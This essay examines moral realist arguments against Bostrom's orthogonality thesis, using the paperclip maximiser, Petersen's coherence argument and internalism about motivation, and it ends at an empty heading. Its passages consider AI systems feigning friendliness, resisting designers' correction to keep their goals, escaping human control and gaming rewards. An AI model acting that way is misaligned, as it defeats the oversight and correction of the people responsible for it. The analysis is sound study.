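# Would a superintelligence be moral? Moral realist objections to the orthogonality thesis

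## The orthogonality thesis and the realist argument against it

The orthogonality thesis holds, roughly, that a mind can be extremely intelligent and still want almost anything, however pointless or cruel. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in 2012, and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous. Those arguments mostly concern superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. If the thesis is right, nobody can infer that an AI will treat people decently just because it is superintelligent. Moral realist critics of the thesis argue that there are moral truths, and that a superintelligence would discover them and then act on them.

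The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces it to Bostrom's work of 2003. In the usual story, the machine turns the whole world into paperclips, including people, though it bears them no grudge. It may understand human ethics well enough to write a fine essay on why killing is wrong, but it doesn't care that killing is wrong. The dispute is over whether such a mind could exist.

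### What Bostrom claimed

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it serves some further goal. A paperclip maximiser might study metallurgy or pretend to be friendly as instrumental goals. Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that the maximiser can do science well without loving it. It only has to see that science leads to more paperclips.

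The thesis is about final goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) writes: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." On a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, every point would represent a logically possible agent. He then restates the idea more cautiously, saying that "more or less any" level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less any" final goal.

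The hedges cover some real exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complex motivations, or the processing power to connect them to its decisions. A self-modifying mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong writes more bluntly in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient has a goal that conflicts with its own intelligence. An agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is can't function as an intelligent being. Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to goals of feasible complexity that make no intrinsic reference to the agent's intelligence. These exceptions don't help the critics much, because the goal of making paperclips meets both conditions.

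Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends are. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word. Bostrom avoids "rationality" on its own because some philosophers give it a broader meaning. Derek Parfit, for example, thought it irrational to be indifferent to one's own pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom can agree that such a person is irrational without calling them unintelligent.

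Bostrom defends defining intelligence as instrumental skill on the grounds that this skill is what matters for predicting what a system will do. Arbital makes the same point with an agent that can build Dyson spheres, structures that capture the energy of a whole star. Refusing to call this agent intelligent would not make it any less powerful. The definition doesn't make the orthogonality thesis trivially true, though it can look that way, because it could still turn out that no agent can have that much instrumental skill without acquiring moral motives.

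Arbital illustrates the orthogonality thesis by supposing that aliens offered humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could go through the same reasoning. Arbital also makes the bolder claim that such an agent need not be twisted or defective in any way. That would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake required a blind spot that making them for money did not, such as a failure of self-reflection that kept the agent from noticing how pointless paperclips are. A critic who thinks that intelligence and values are connected has to find something like this blind spot.

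### Why a clever agent would keep a silly goal

Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to preserve its present final goals, because changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. A superintelligence could presumably rewrite itself, but by this argument it would have a reason not to replace a silly goal with a better one. Arbital illustrates goal preservation with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses the pill because he doesn't want murders to happen and can foresee that he would commit some after taking it.

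In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) explains how a paperclip maximiser would evaluate a different goal. Suppose something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard of "better", and so far its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, switching is usually worse.

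An agent would usually keep its final goals, but Bostrom lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or drop part of its goals because storing them takes too many resources. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip in reach, unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The paperclip maximiser calculates that obeying would lead to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström treat cases that depend on the agent's environment as counterexamples to a strong thesis, on which nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible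 in any environment. These cases do not refute a weaker thesis, on which each pairing is possible in some environment.

In all these cases the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change. The realist has in mind an agent that changes its goal because the new one really is better. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't do that. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser, since its real goal would have been something like "paperclips until I find something worthier". He later concedes that this reply has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals of the paperclip kind are possible. The concession seems right, since goal preservation explains why an agent moved only by its existing goals would keep those goals, but can't show that a superintelligence would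 be such an agent.

### Possible, buildable, likely

People often confuse three claims about a superintelligent paperclip maximiser: that such a mind is possible, that humans could build one if they could build a superintelligence at all, and that they are likely to build one.

Bostrom claims only that high intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He says in a footnote that this does not imply that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal would be practically easy. Armstrong argues both that such agents can exist and that humans could build them, though he doesn't claim to have proved the latter. He also expects real AIs to come from particular teams with particular aims, and so probably to have only a narrow range of the possible goals. For designers, the thesis is therefore mainly a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. The likelihood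 of a bad outcome is a separate question. The word "orthogonal" is unhelpful because it suggests "uncorrelated" to many readers. Bostrom's thesis would still be true even if intelligence and good goals went together in nearly every AI ever built.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic", arguing that evolved intelligence is bound up with values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This may be a good reason to think that evolution won't produce paperclip maximisers, but it is a poor reason to think them impossible. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the orthogonality thesis as the view that rationality and morality are "entirely independent dimensions", in contrast to a Kantian tradition on which more rational beings are better at understanding and following morality. Bostrom's claim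 is weaker, and a Kantian could accept it while holding that a paperclip maximiser, however skilled, isn't fully rational.

To defend the orthogonality thesis, it is enough to show that a superintelligence could lack moral goals. A realist who says that a superintelligence would be moral whatever its makers did has to deny that possibility, so a single coherent counterexample would refute the view. People who warn of catastrophe also have to show that someone could build such a system and that this is likely enough to worry about, so their critics need only show that it is unlikely. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning about the world and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other, so that highly intelligent systems would by default acquire moral abilities too. As Dung says, this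 is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If such systems also acquired moral goals by default, the warnings would still be much weaker.

Armstrong separates two ways in which the thesis could fail for the superintelligences that humans might design:

- **Incompleteness:** there are large categories of goals that none of them could have.
- **Convergence:** all of them would have one of a small set of goals, where "small" means smaller than the present range of human motivations.

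Incompleteness is enough to refute orthogonality, but it wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. A superintelligence might be unable to adopt making paperclips as its goal but still able to adopt cruelty. Convergence isn't enough either, since every superintelligence might end up caring only about its own survival. The realist needs them to converge on morality. Häggström, drawing on a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, whereas on the realist view they all end at the goal that objective morality prescribes. There could also be a few end points, in which case designers would want to start an AI in a region that leads to a good one.

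### The argument in four premises

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants. It leaves open whether knowing those truths motivates people to act on them. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required is necessarily motivated, at least to some degree, to do it. Motivational externalists think someone can sincerely make that judgement and have no motivation at all. The two camps disagree about the amoralist, who understands morality well but is not moved by it. Externalists see no contradiction in such a person, while internalists generally reply that the amoralist isn't making genuine moral judgements.

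On the Humean view, named after David Hume, a belief can't motivate action without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains the usual argument, which is that beliefs are supposed to fit the world while desires are supposed to make the world fit them, so having one never amounts to having the other. The Humean view is perhaps still the dominant one, and some moral realists, including Railton, hold it. It would support the orthogonality thesis, though Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't presuppose it. A realist who accepts the Humean view has to explain why every superintelligence would have the desire it needs in order to be motivated by moral knowledge.

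With these terms in place, the realist argument runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Whoever knows them is moved, at least to some degree, to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs all the agent's other motives.

Therefore a superintelligence would act morally.

Häggström calls the combination of realism, knowability and compelling motivation the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The name is fair, because philosophers contest every part and the argument works only if all three are true. Knowability is probably the easiest to accept if realism is true. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, whose objection Häggström is answering, point out that a superintelligence by definition outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest, including ethics.

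Moral realism alone does little to refute the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at Go works out that killing all humans would mean more violations of the Ten Commandments. Häggström imagines it reacting with "Yes, but so what". If the Ten Commandments were the objective moral truth, the machine might easily learn that fact too, but whether it then acted differently would depend entirely on the link between moral knowledge and motivation. A realist who is also an externalist about moral motivation can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis in full. Defenders of the thesis need not be relativists, either. On Arbital's account, the paperclip maximiser chooses what to do by working out which action yields the most paperclips. It never considers what is good, so it isn't disagreeing with anyone about that question.

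Premise 4, that the moral motive wins, is easy to miss because the word "internalism" can refer to a view that includes it. The internalism in Häggström's Tall Order "compels" an agent to act morally. Ordinary internalism guarantees only some motivation, which a stronger desire can override, and many internalists allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat it altogether. Dung notes that some internalists claim this motivation only for people who are, say, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. One view strong enough to supply premise 4, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is J. L. Mackie's reading of Plato, on which knowledge of the Good makes the philosopher-kings pursue it against any contrary inclination. Mackie thought that objective values would have to motivate people in this way, and concluded that there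 are none. Contemporary philosophers, including realists, apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding.

If premises 1 to 3 are true, then even without premise 4, a superintelligence that cares only about paperclips is impossible, because it would have at least some moral motivation. But a superintelligence could still have that motivation and turn people into paperclips anyway.

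Even the full Tall Order would not guarantee human survival. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires us to maximise pleasure. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reason to convert all available matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and human brains are far from the most efficient use of that matter. Dung responds to such possibilities by saying that if human extinction really were morally good, we probably ought not to resist it.

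Most specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accept or lean towards the premise of moral realism, but they are divided on internalism. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35% of these specialists favour moral realism and 25.88% anti-realism, while 41.18% favour internalism and 44.80% externalism. Respondents from all fields divide about as evenly on the second question, with 41.01% for internalism and 39.33% for externalism in PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*.

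These figures do not show how many people hold both views. If the same specialists answered both questions, the share who are both realists and internalists could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. If the two views were independent, it would be about 27%, but Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, which would lower the share. The survey also asked only "internalism or externalism?", so a philosopher could choose internalism without having a view on whether the moral motive outweighs other motives.

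## Can a final goal be irrational? Future Tuesday Indifference and Petersen's argument from coherence

A critic of the orthogonality thesis can argue from rationality instead of moral truths. If some final goals are irrational in themselves, a sufficiently rational mind might not have them, and turning people into paperclips could be one of them.

The standard example of an irrational preference is Parfit's Future Tuesday Indifference, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A man cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that fall on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. If on Sunday he has to choose between an operation on Tuesday that causes 90 units of pain and one on Wednesday that causes 10, he counts the Tuesday pain as 0, books Tuesday, and suffers nine times as much. He knows that the operation will hurt and that he is the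 one it will hurt, so he isn't mistaken about any fact. Parfit concludes that the preference itself is irrational.

The philosopher Steve Petersen suggests in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) that if Parfit is right that a final goal can be irrational, making paperclips at the expense of sentient beings may be irrational too, in which case a rational superintelligence won't do it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says that Parfit and the philosopher Peter Singer both hoped the capacity for instrumental reasoning might lead to moral insight, and contrasts them with Bostrom and Hume.

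Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit's man is irrational. He replies that the man could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality", and so be highly intelligent, even if he lacks a sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality might require. Given Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence", this is enough to protect the orthogonality thesis. To refute it with this example, a critic would have to show that the man is also bad at planning.

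### Hortense, Indy and the experience machine

Petersen tries to show this with a character invented by Sharon Street, a philosopher who defends the rationality of Future Tuesday Indifference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and try to cancel, so she has to arrange in advance to prevent that, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember every detail of the plan and try to defeat it. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself".

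In Petersen's view, Hortense changes her final goals twice a week, so by Bostrom's own argument for goal preservation she looks instrumentally irrational.

This seems too quick. Goal preservation is a reason to prevent one's goals from changing, and Hortense acts on that reason when she hires the thugs, but she can't prevent the change itself. If she could rewrite her own mind, she could end the conflict on any Wednesday by deleting the concern about present pain that returns each Tuesday. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström make a more general point in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*: a somewhat irrational AI would usually achieve its goals better by making itself rational. After the edit, Hortense would no longer be in conflict with herself, but she would still be indifferent to pain on Tuesdays.

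A paperclip maximiser doesn't need the edit, because it wants paperclips every day and so its present and future preferences don't conflict. If Hortense is irrational because her preferences conflict over time, her case gives no reason to think that making paperclips is irrational. The critic needs an example of an agent whose preference never changes but is still irrational.

Street also describes Indy, an agent whose preference stays constant, and she thinks he is not so obviously irrational. Indy goes through a regular psychological cycle, so that on Tuesdays he still feels pain but is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk. He doesn't mind Tuesday pain beforehand, at the time or afterwards. Petersen accepts that Indy is coherent, because Indy avoids the same thing every day of the week, which is the distress that pain normally causes.

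For the same reason, Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, argues that Indy is the wrong test case. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, Indy could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His Tuesday experiences differ from his other experiences, and he may be responding to that difference and not to the day. Chappell wants an agent whose pain feels the same all week and who discounts it only because it falls on a Tuesday. He therefore imagines an experience machine, which can produce any experience in full, and offers two options:

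- On Tuesday, the machine gives the agent the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself.
- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy takes the Tuesday option, he is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays, and Chappell thinks he then looks as irrational as Parfit's man. If he takes the Wednesday option, he is sane, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays.

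The experience machine removes the two complications, the conflict between selves and the calm on Tuesday. But Chappell's last step still relies on intuition, since he gives no further argument that the Tuesday option is irrational. Even if the intuition is right, Bostrom's reply still applies, because a man could choose intense suffering on Tuesday and organise his week around it with perfect skill.

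This man also differs from a paperclip maximiser, and how much depends on why his preference is irrational. Yonatan Shemmer's *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (2020) discusses how subjectivists, who think a person's reasons come from what that person desires or cares about, can account for reasons to prevent future agony. Many of them count only present desires, and Parfit objected that this leaves someone who doesn't care about future agony with no reason to prevent it. David Sobel answers with a "transfer principle", on which you have a reason now to help bring about anything you will later have a reason to get. The man on the operating table will want the pain to stop, so by this principle he already has a reason on Sunday to avoid it.

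Shemmer rejects Sobel's principle. If you will one day lose your intellectual interests and live only for money, it is hard to believe that you must start working towards that future fortune now, when it doesn't attract you. But even if Sobel is right, his principle gives no reason to criticise a paperclip maximiser. All its future desires will be for paperclips, so the only reasons that transfer to the present are reasons to make paperclips.

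Parfit's own explanation, as an objectivist, was that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whatever they now want. This explanation could also apply to a paperclip maximiser. If other people's suffering gives every agent a reason in the same way, the maximiser is ignoring that reason. But Parfit's example concerns a man who neglects his own pain, and someone could agree that this is irrational while denying that every possible mind has a reason to care about anyone else's pain.

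### Petersen's argument from coherence

In his main argument, Petersen plays "devil's advocate" against Bostrom and tries to show that a machine built to make paperclips would probably become ethical as it worked out what its goal was. He uses premises that he thinks Bostrom mostly accepts, and he doesn't need to show that making paperclips is irrational.

Petersen first points out that "maximise paperclips" is a vague instruction. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips that are only 20 nanometres long, snap at once, or exist only in a computer simulation. Nor does it specify whether clips count if they look like the ones on our desks but nobody could ever use them, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more paperclips. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the machine is much less dangerous. Showing it a sample and asking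 for "things like this" doesn't settle this, because the machine would still have to know which features of the sample were important.

Programmers can't answer all such questions in advance, so the machine has to learn the answers. Bostrom likewise considers human values far too complex to write out in code. But it is hard to see how any agent could learn a final goal. An agent can learn an instrumental goal by checking whether it serves some further goal. If it revises its final goal for a reason, then the standard behind that reason seems to have been its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and isn't learning. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". Häggström relied on its first half when he said that a machine willing to drop paperclips for something worthier was never a paperclip maximiser.

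Petersen's solution is to use coherence as the standard. He borrows from specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making vague ends more specific. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, we could say that he has a new final goal, or that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it. Happiness is such a vague goal that it is hard to distinguish working out what it is from working out how to get it. On Petersen's account, an agent like Scrooge adjusts his goals and beliefs, any of which he may revise, until they fit together. A machine whose goal both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometres would have to settle the conflict. If it wanted paperclips made from a material that doesn't exist, it would have to give that up. Petersen thinks that coherence is substantial enough to guide this reasoning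 but too formal to count as a goal itself.

An agent with a settled plan also needs its future selves to cooperate with it, which Hortense's did not do. But for software, it may be unclear who those future selves are. If a program copies itself onto two computers overnight, neither copy is uniquely the original. Bostrom suggests that it might be better to identify such agents by their shared goals than by their bodies or memories, and he calls a series of agents united by a goal a "teleological thread". Petersen infers that a paperclip maximiser would see no important difference between its future self and a distinct descendant that carried on its goal. He calls both successors.

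Thomas Nagel and Parfit had already tried to extend a person's concern for their future self to other people. The usual objection is that I will later benefit from a sacrifice I make for my future self, but not from one I make for someone else. Petersen replies that this depends on there being a clear fact about which future person is me, and for minds that can be copied there may be no such fact.

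So far Petersen is mostly following Bostrom, but he then applies the reasoning to the past. The machine directs its successors towards its goal, and it can see that its predecessors, including its human designers, directed it towards theirs. It can work out why the designers wanted paperclips, so it will aim to make useful ones.

The designer might be a mad scientist who wants revenge on her old boss at an office supply shop. Petersen answers that she has predecessors too, and that while the machine is still working out its goal, it will find no sharp line between her goals and those of other people. It therefore has to look for coherence among the conflicting goals of all creatures, which he says "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". He compares this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more carefully.

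This argument does not require mind-independent moral truths. The machine reasons only about goals that creatures actually have, so an anti-realist could accept every step. A realist, however, could object that the result might not be morality, because if most creatures had cruel goals, the most coherent combination of goals could also be cruel.

### Which paperclips count?

Petersen's example of a coherence reasoner is a design that Bostrom calls "AI-VL", adapted from work by Daniel Dewey. Such a machine considers many utility functions, each of which gives a score to every possible outcome. It doesn't know which of them is the right one, so it gives each a probability and uses the weighted average:

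estimated value of an outcome = P(U₁ is right) × U₁ + P(U₂ is right) × U₂ + …

In an invented example, a machine is unsure which of two utility functions is right. U₁ counts every paperclip, and U₂ counts only those that can hold paper. Plan A makes 100 useless clips, and plan B makes 40 usable ones. Plan B scores 40 under either function, while plan A scores 100 under U₁ and 0 under U₂. If the machine gives U₁ a probability of 0.3, plan A has an expected score of 30, so plan B is better. At 0.5, plan A has an expected score of 50 and is better, as it is for any probability above 0.4.

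The machine can know everything about wire and paper and still choose either plan. Its choice depends on the probabilities, which come from what Bostrom calls a "value criterion", the machine's standard for which utility function is right. One of his examples is to realise whatever values he has described in a sealed envelope. A machine with that criterion would study Bostrom to guess what he wrote. If the criterion instead defined a clip as whatever the factory's camera registers as one, the machine would have no reason to study anyone's intentions.

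Petersen says in the original paper that nobody knows how to specify a good criterion. He later adds, in *Machines learning values* (2020), that the criterion seems to be the machine's real final goal, and quotes Bostrom's remark that learning "changes only the AI's beliefs about the goal". That brings back Hume's dilemma, because the machine learns what its goal requires, much as a detective learns who committed a crime, but never learns to have a different goal. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a similar difficulty for proposals to construct values by some procedure, since somebody has to specify the procedure. It also says that if there are objective moral facts, the problem becomes one of estimating them, but moral realism supplies no method for inferring the correct values from data about behaviour.

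The 2020 paper describes another danger, which Petersen calls "thinkful wishing". This is the reverse of wishful thinking: people adjust their desires to suit the facts, as when someone who can't reach the grapes decides they never wanted them. A machine that revises its goals in the light of its beliefs will be under pressure to do the same. In the example above, its best plan has an expected score of 40 when the chance that useless clips count is 0.3. If it could persuade itself that they certainly count, its best plan would score 100. It would then make nothing but useless clips, even though its goals and beliefs would fit together very well.

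### Coherent villains, simple goals and predecessors

Christine Korsgaard defends the Kantian view that being a coherent agent is enough to make one ethical. Allan Gibbard objected that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen accepts that the Kantian view is highly controversial. He thinks coherence leads to ethics only with the help of certain beliefs, chiefly the belief that there are no sharp lines between agents. But it isn't clear why this belief would reform Caligula. He could agree that the boundary between himself and his victims is vague and still hurt them, because he wants them to suffer. Petersen wrote in 2020 that agents can't seek "pure" coherence and must start from some goals they already have. If so, an agent that starts with cruel goals may end up with a more coherent set of cruel goals.

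Petersen also concedes that his argument doesn't cover a superintelligence with a goal so simple that it needs no learning. Engineers might specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes, and if a machine with that goal could become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to doubt that it could. He suggests that an agent's goal may depend partly on the means it can use, so that anything resourceful enough to be a superintelligence would have a complex goal, but he doesn't argue for this at length. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks it would be easier to build an AI that only calculates digits of pi than one with human-like values, and nothing about the digits of pi seems to need interpreting.

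Dung also notes that developers can already train large, sophisticated models to maximise something as simple as a video game score, and that some systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. He leaves open whether developers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence on such a wide variety of rewards. If they could do so even once with a simple goal, Petersen's argument wouldn't apply to the resulting superintelligence.

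Goal preservation also applies only to an agent's future goals, a difficulty Petersen doesn't discuss. An agent that wants paperclips today has a reason to keep wanting them tomorrow, but if it discovers that it wanted staples yesterday, it has no reason of this kind to go back to staples. Discovering that its designers wanted something else doesn't give it one either, and goal preservation would give it a reason to resist designers who tried to correct it.

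Human beings are a good example. In his later paper, Petersen describes how evolution got people to reproduce by rewarding them for eating, having sex and caring for children, and notes that people have found ways to enjoy some of these rewards without reproducing. Learning this history doesn't make anyone feel obliged to have as many children as possible. Petersen himself says reproduction is not our "one true final goal".

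Petersen could answer that his machine differs because it doesn't yet know what its goal is. But its designers' intentions are evidence about that goal only if the value criterion refers to what the designers meant. If it doesn't, teleological threads don't make those intentions relevant, because the members of a thread must share a goal. A machine that wants paperclips may regard its copies as continuations of itself, but most humans don't have its goal and so are not part of its thread. Uncertainty about the goal doesn't automatically include them either, because the machine may be unsure whether to count flimsy, tiny or simulated clips and still give no weight to any utility function that mentions human welfare.

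Dung, who cites Petersen's 2020 paper, relies on goal preservation to argue that a superintelligence might have no motive to change its final goal. This argument works for a machine whose final goal is fully specified, but it doesn't quite answer Petersen, whose machine is still filling in the details of a vague goal. The objection about the value criterion seems more damaging.

Petersen put the chance that superintelligences will "automatically be superethical" at about 30%, explaining that his argument combines several claims and is less likely to be right than any one of them. He doesn't say how he reached the figure. His summary lists five claims that he attributes to Bostrom and adds his own about predecessors. If each of the six independently had an 82% chance of being true, all six would be true about 30% of the time. He thought even 30% was enough to change how much money should go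 to AI safety rather than to other causes, such as famine relief, though he also wanted people to "tread very carefully".

By 2020 Petersen was calling the comfort offered by his earlier paper "pretty cold", and had turned to how to design a machine that would learn good values. He suggests giving it many simple goals, such as seeing smiles, hearing laughter and getting reports from people that they are happy, with rules for balancing them. It would then be harder for the machine to meet its goals with nothing but photographs of smiles, and it might theorise that happiness is the common cause of most of these signals. Petersen doesn't know which simple goals to include or in what proportions, and he warns that we are likely to get only one attempt at a superintelligence.

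## Would knowing what is right move a superintelligence to do it?

The usual realist argument is that a superintelligence would find out what is right, and that this knowledge would move it to act. This is more direct than Petersen's argument, which doesn't require the machine to discover that anything is objectively right.

### Would it find out?

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, compares morality with mathematics. To take over the world, an AI would need calculus and a grasp of modal facts, which concern what is possible or necessary, such as the fact that no bachelor can be married. Nobody can see or weigh such facts, so the AI would have to work them out by reasoning, and Bentham's Bulldog expects it could work out moral facts in the same way. He replies to people who find a brilliant paperclip maximiser easy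 to imagine that a brilliant creationist is easy to imagine too, yet we would still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution.

One reader of the essay objected that people once thought Euclid's parallel postulate was the only option, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. An alien intelligence might likewise start from different moral axioms and reason from them without error. This is mainly an objection to realism itself, but even a realist has to explain how a machine would identify the true axioms. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, also compares moral truths with mathematical ones, but she claims only "a decent chance" that humans and AI would agree about them, because how anyone discovers them is an open question.

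Mistakes in mathematics are also easier to detect than moral mistakes. If a machine gets its calculus wrong, its rockets miss. But a paperclip maximiser with false moral beliefs could make just as many paperclips as one with true beliefs, provided that it knows what humans believe about morality and can predict what they will do. Its goal therefore gives it a reason to learn mathematics and human psychology, but no obvious reason to learn what is right.

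A superintelligence might discover what is right, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept this. Dung allows that it might be better than anyone at answering the question "What ought I to do?", but he argues that this is an ability, whereas the thesis is about goals. Bentham's Bulldog isn't certain of his own conclusion. He puts the probability of moral realism at about 85% and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50%.

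### Would it question its own goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a superintelligence would ask whether its own goal was any good, which a machine could fail to do even if it knew a great deal about ethics. They are criticising the argument that AI threatens human survival. That argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control. They think each claim is true, but of a different kind of intelligence. To escape control, a machine needs general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which takes its goal as given.

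Müller and Cannon discuss Stephen Omohundro's example of a computer whose goal is to play chess as well as possible. It realises that it would do better with more computing power, and perhaps with no humans alive. To realise this, it must consider the world beyond the board. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can do this couldn't also wonder whether chess matters so much. They also imagine a superintelligent Go program that can think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but can't think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They write that the line between what it can and can't think "seems to be arbitrary".

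They mention four ways in which someone might explain why reflection wouldn't reform such a machine. Häggström considers each of them:

- **It can't reflect on its goals.** He rules this out, because a superintelligence can think about anything humans can.
- **It can reflect but doesn't.** It will certainly think about its instrumental goals. How often it would examine its final goal is unclear, and may depend on its design.
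- **It reflects but doesn't revise.** He expects this in nearly all cases, because the machine would judge any new goal by its present one.
- **It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.** He rules this out by definition, since an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

Häggström argues that the Go program can consider every thought that Müller and Cannon list, but that doesn't mean it would accept them. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games of Go, the claim that killing everyone has negative utility is also false when the number of wins stays the same, and a superintelligence would reject it because it reasons well.

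A realist will answer that "better" doesn't mean "better for winning at Go". Häggström accepts that most of his reasoning fails if there are moral truths that compel whoever knows them. This is the circularity he admitted in his answer to Lindenfors, since he assumes that the machine has no standard except its present goal. His definition of a goal causes a similar difficulty. Suppose a machine concludes that paperclips are worthless but carries on making them. By Häggström's definition it never revised its goal, so it doesn't fit the last description on the list. Yet the dispute is about this machine, since it has moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon discuss it separately, question whether such a machine is possible, and say that anyone who relies on it needs to argue for it.

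They also point out that people reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Dung replies that the final goals of humans may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This is not very convincing, because a hunger striker may still want to eat but acts on a moral conviction instead, and a realist only needs a superintelligence to act on moral convictions in the same way. Dung also replies that humans and AI systems may differ, because training may fix an AI's final goals by a process that has nothing to do with its reasoning. That seems a better reply, though it depends on how developers build a superintelligence.

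### Bostrom's replies

If Hume was right that beliefs can't motivate without a desire, moral knowledge alone won't change what a machine does. Bostrom also offers four replies to people who think Hume was wrong. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012) criticises several of them.

One reply is that an agent may have standing desires strong enough to override any motivating belief. Knowing that killing is wrong might move a superintelligence a little, while its desire for paperclips moves it much more. Danaher doubts this because he thinks a moral belief gives its holder a decisive reason and so should motivate very strongly. But a decisive reason need not be the strongest motive. Many smokers believe they have decisive reason to quit and still smoke. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people have overcome some of the desires evolution gave them by reflecting on them,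 and that an AI could do the same. This shows that reflection can overcome a desire, but Bostrom's argument requires only that it could fail to do so.

Bostrom also suggests that a machine could be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Danaher objects that skill at choosing means to ends must include the ability to form accurate beliefs about the world. That is true, but a paperclip maximiser may need accurate beliefs only about what leads to paperclips, and calculus would help it with those more than ethics would.

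A third possibility is a mind so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. Bostrom says this would save his thesis if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal. Danaher replies that this amounts to restating the orthogonality thesis, and he seems to be right. The suggestion is still useful because it shows that the realist is assuming a mind organised somewhat like ours.

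Finally, Bostrom supposes that moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. Full comprehension might still require some faculty that an agent could lack while being perfectly rational about means and ends. One candidate is the capacity to feel what others feel, which is central to David Pearce's argument. Müller and Cannon could object that a machine without this faculty would not exceed humans in every domain, and so would not be a superintelligence. Bostrom can accept this and stop calling such a system a superintelligence, since it could still be very powerful.

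### The amoralist machine

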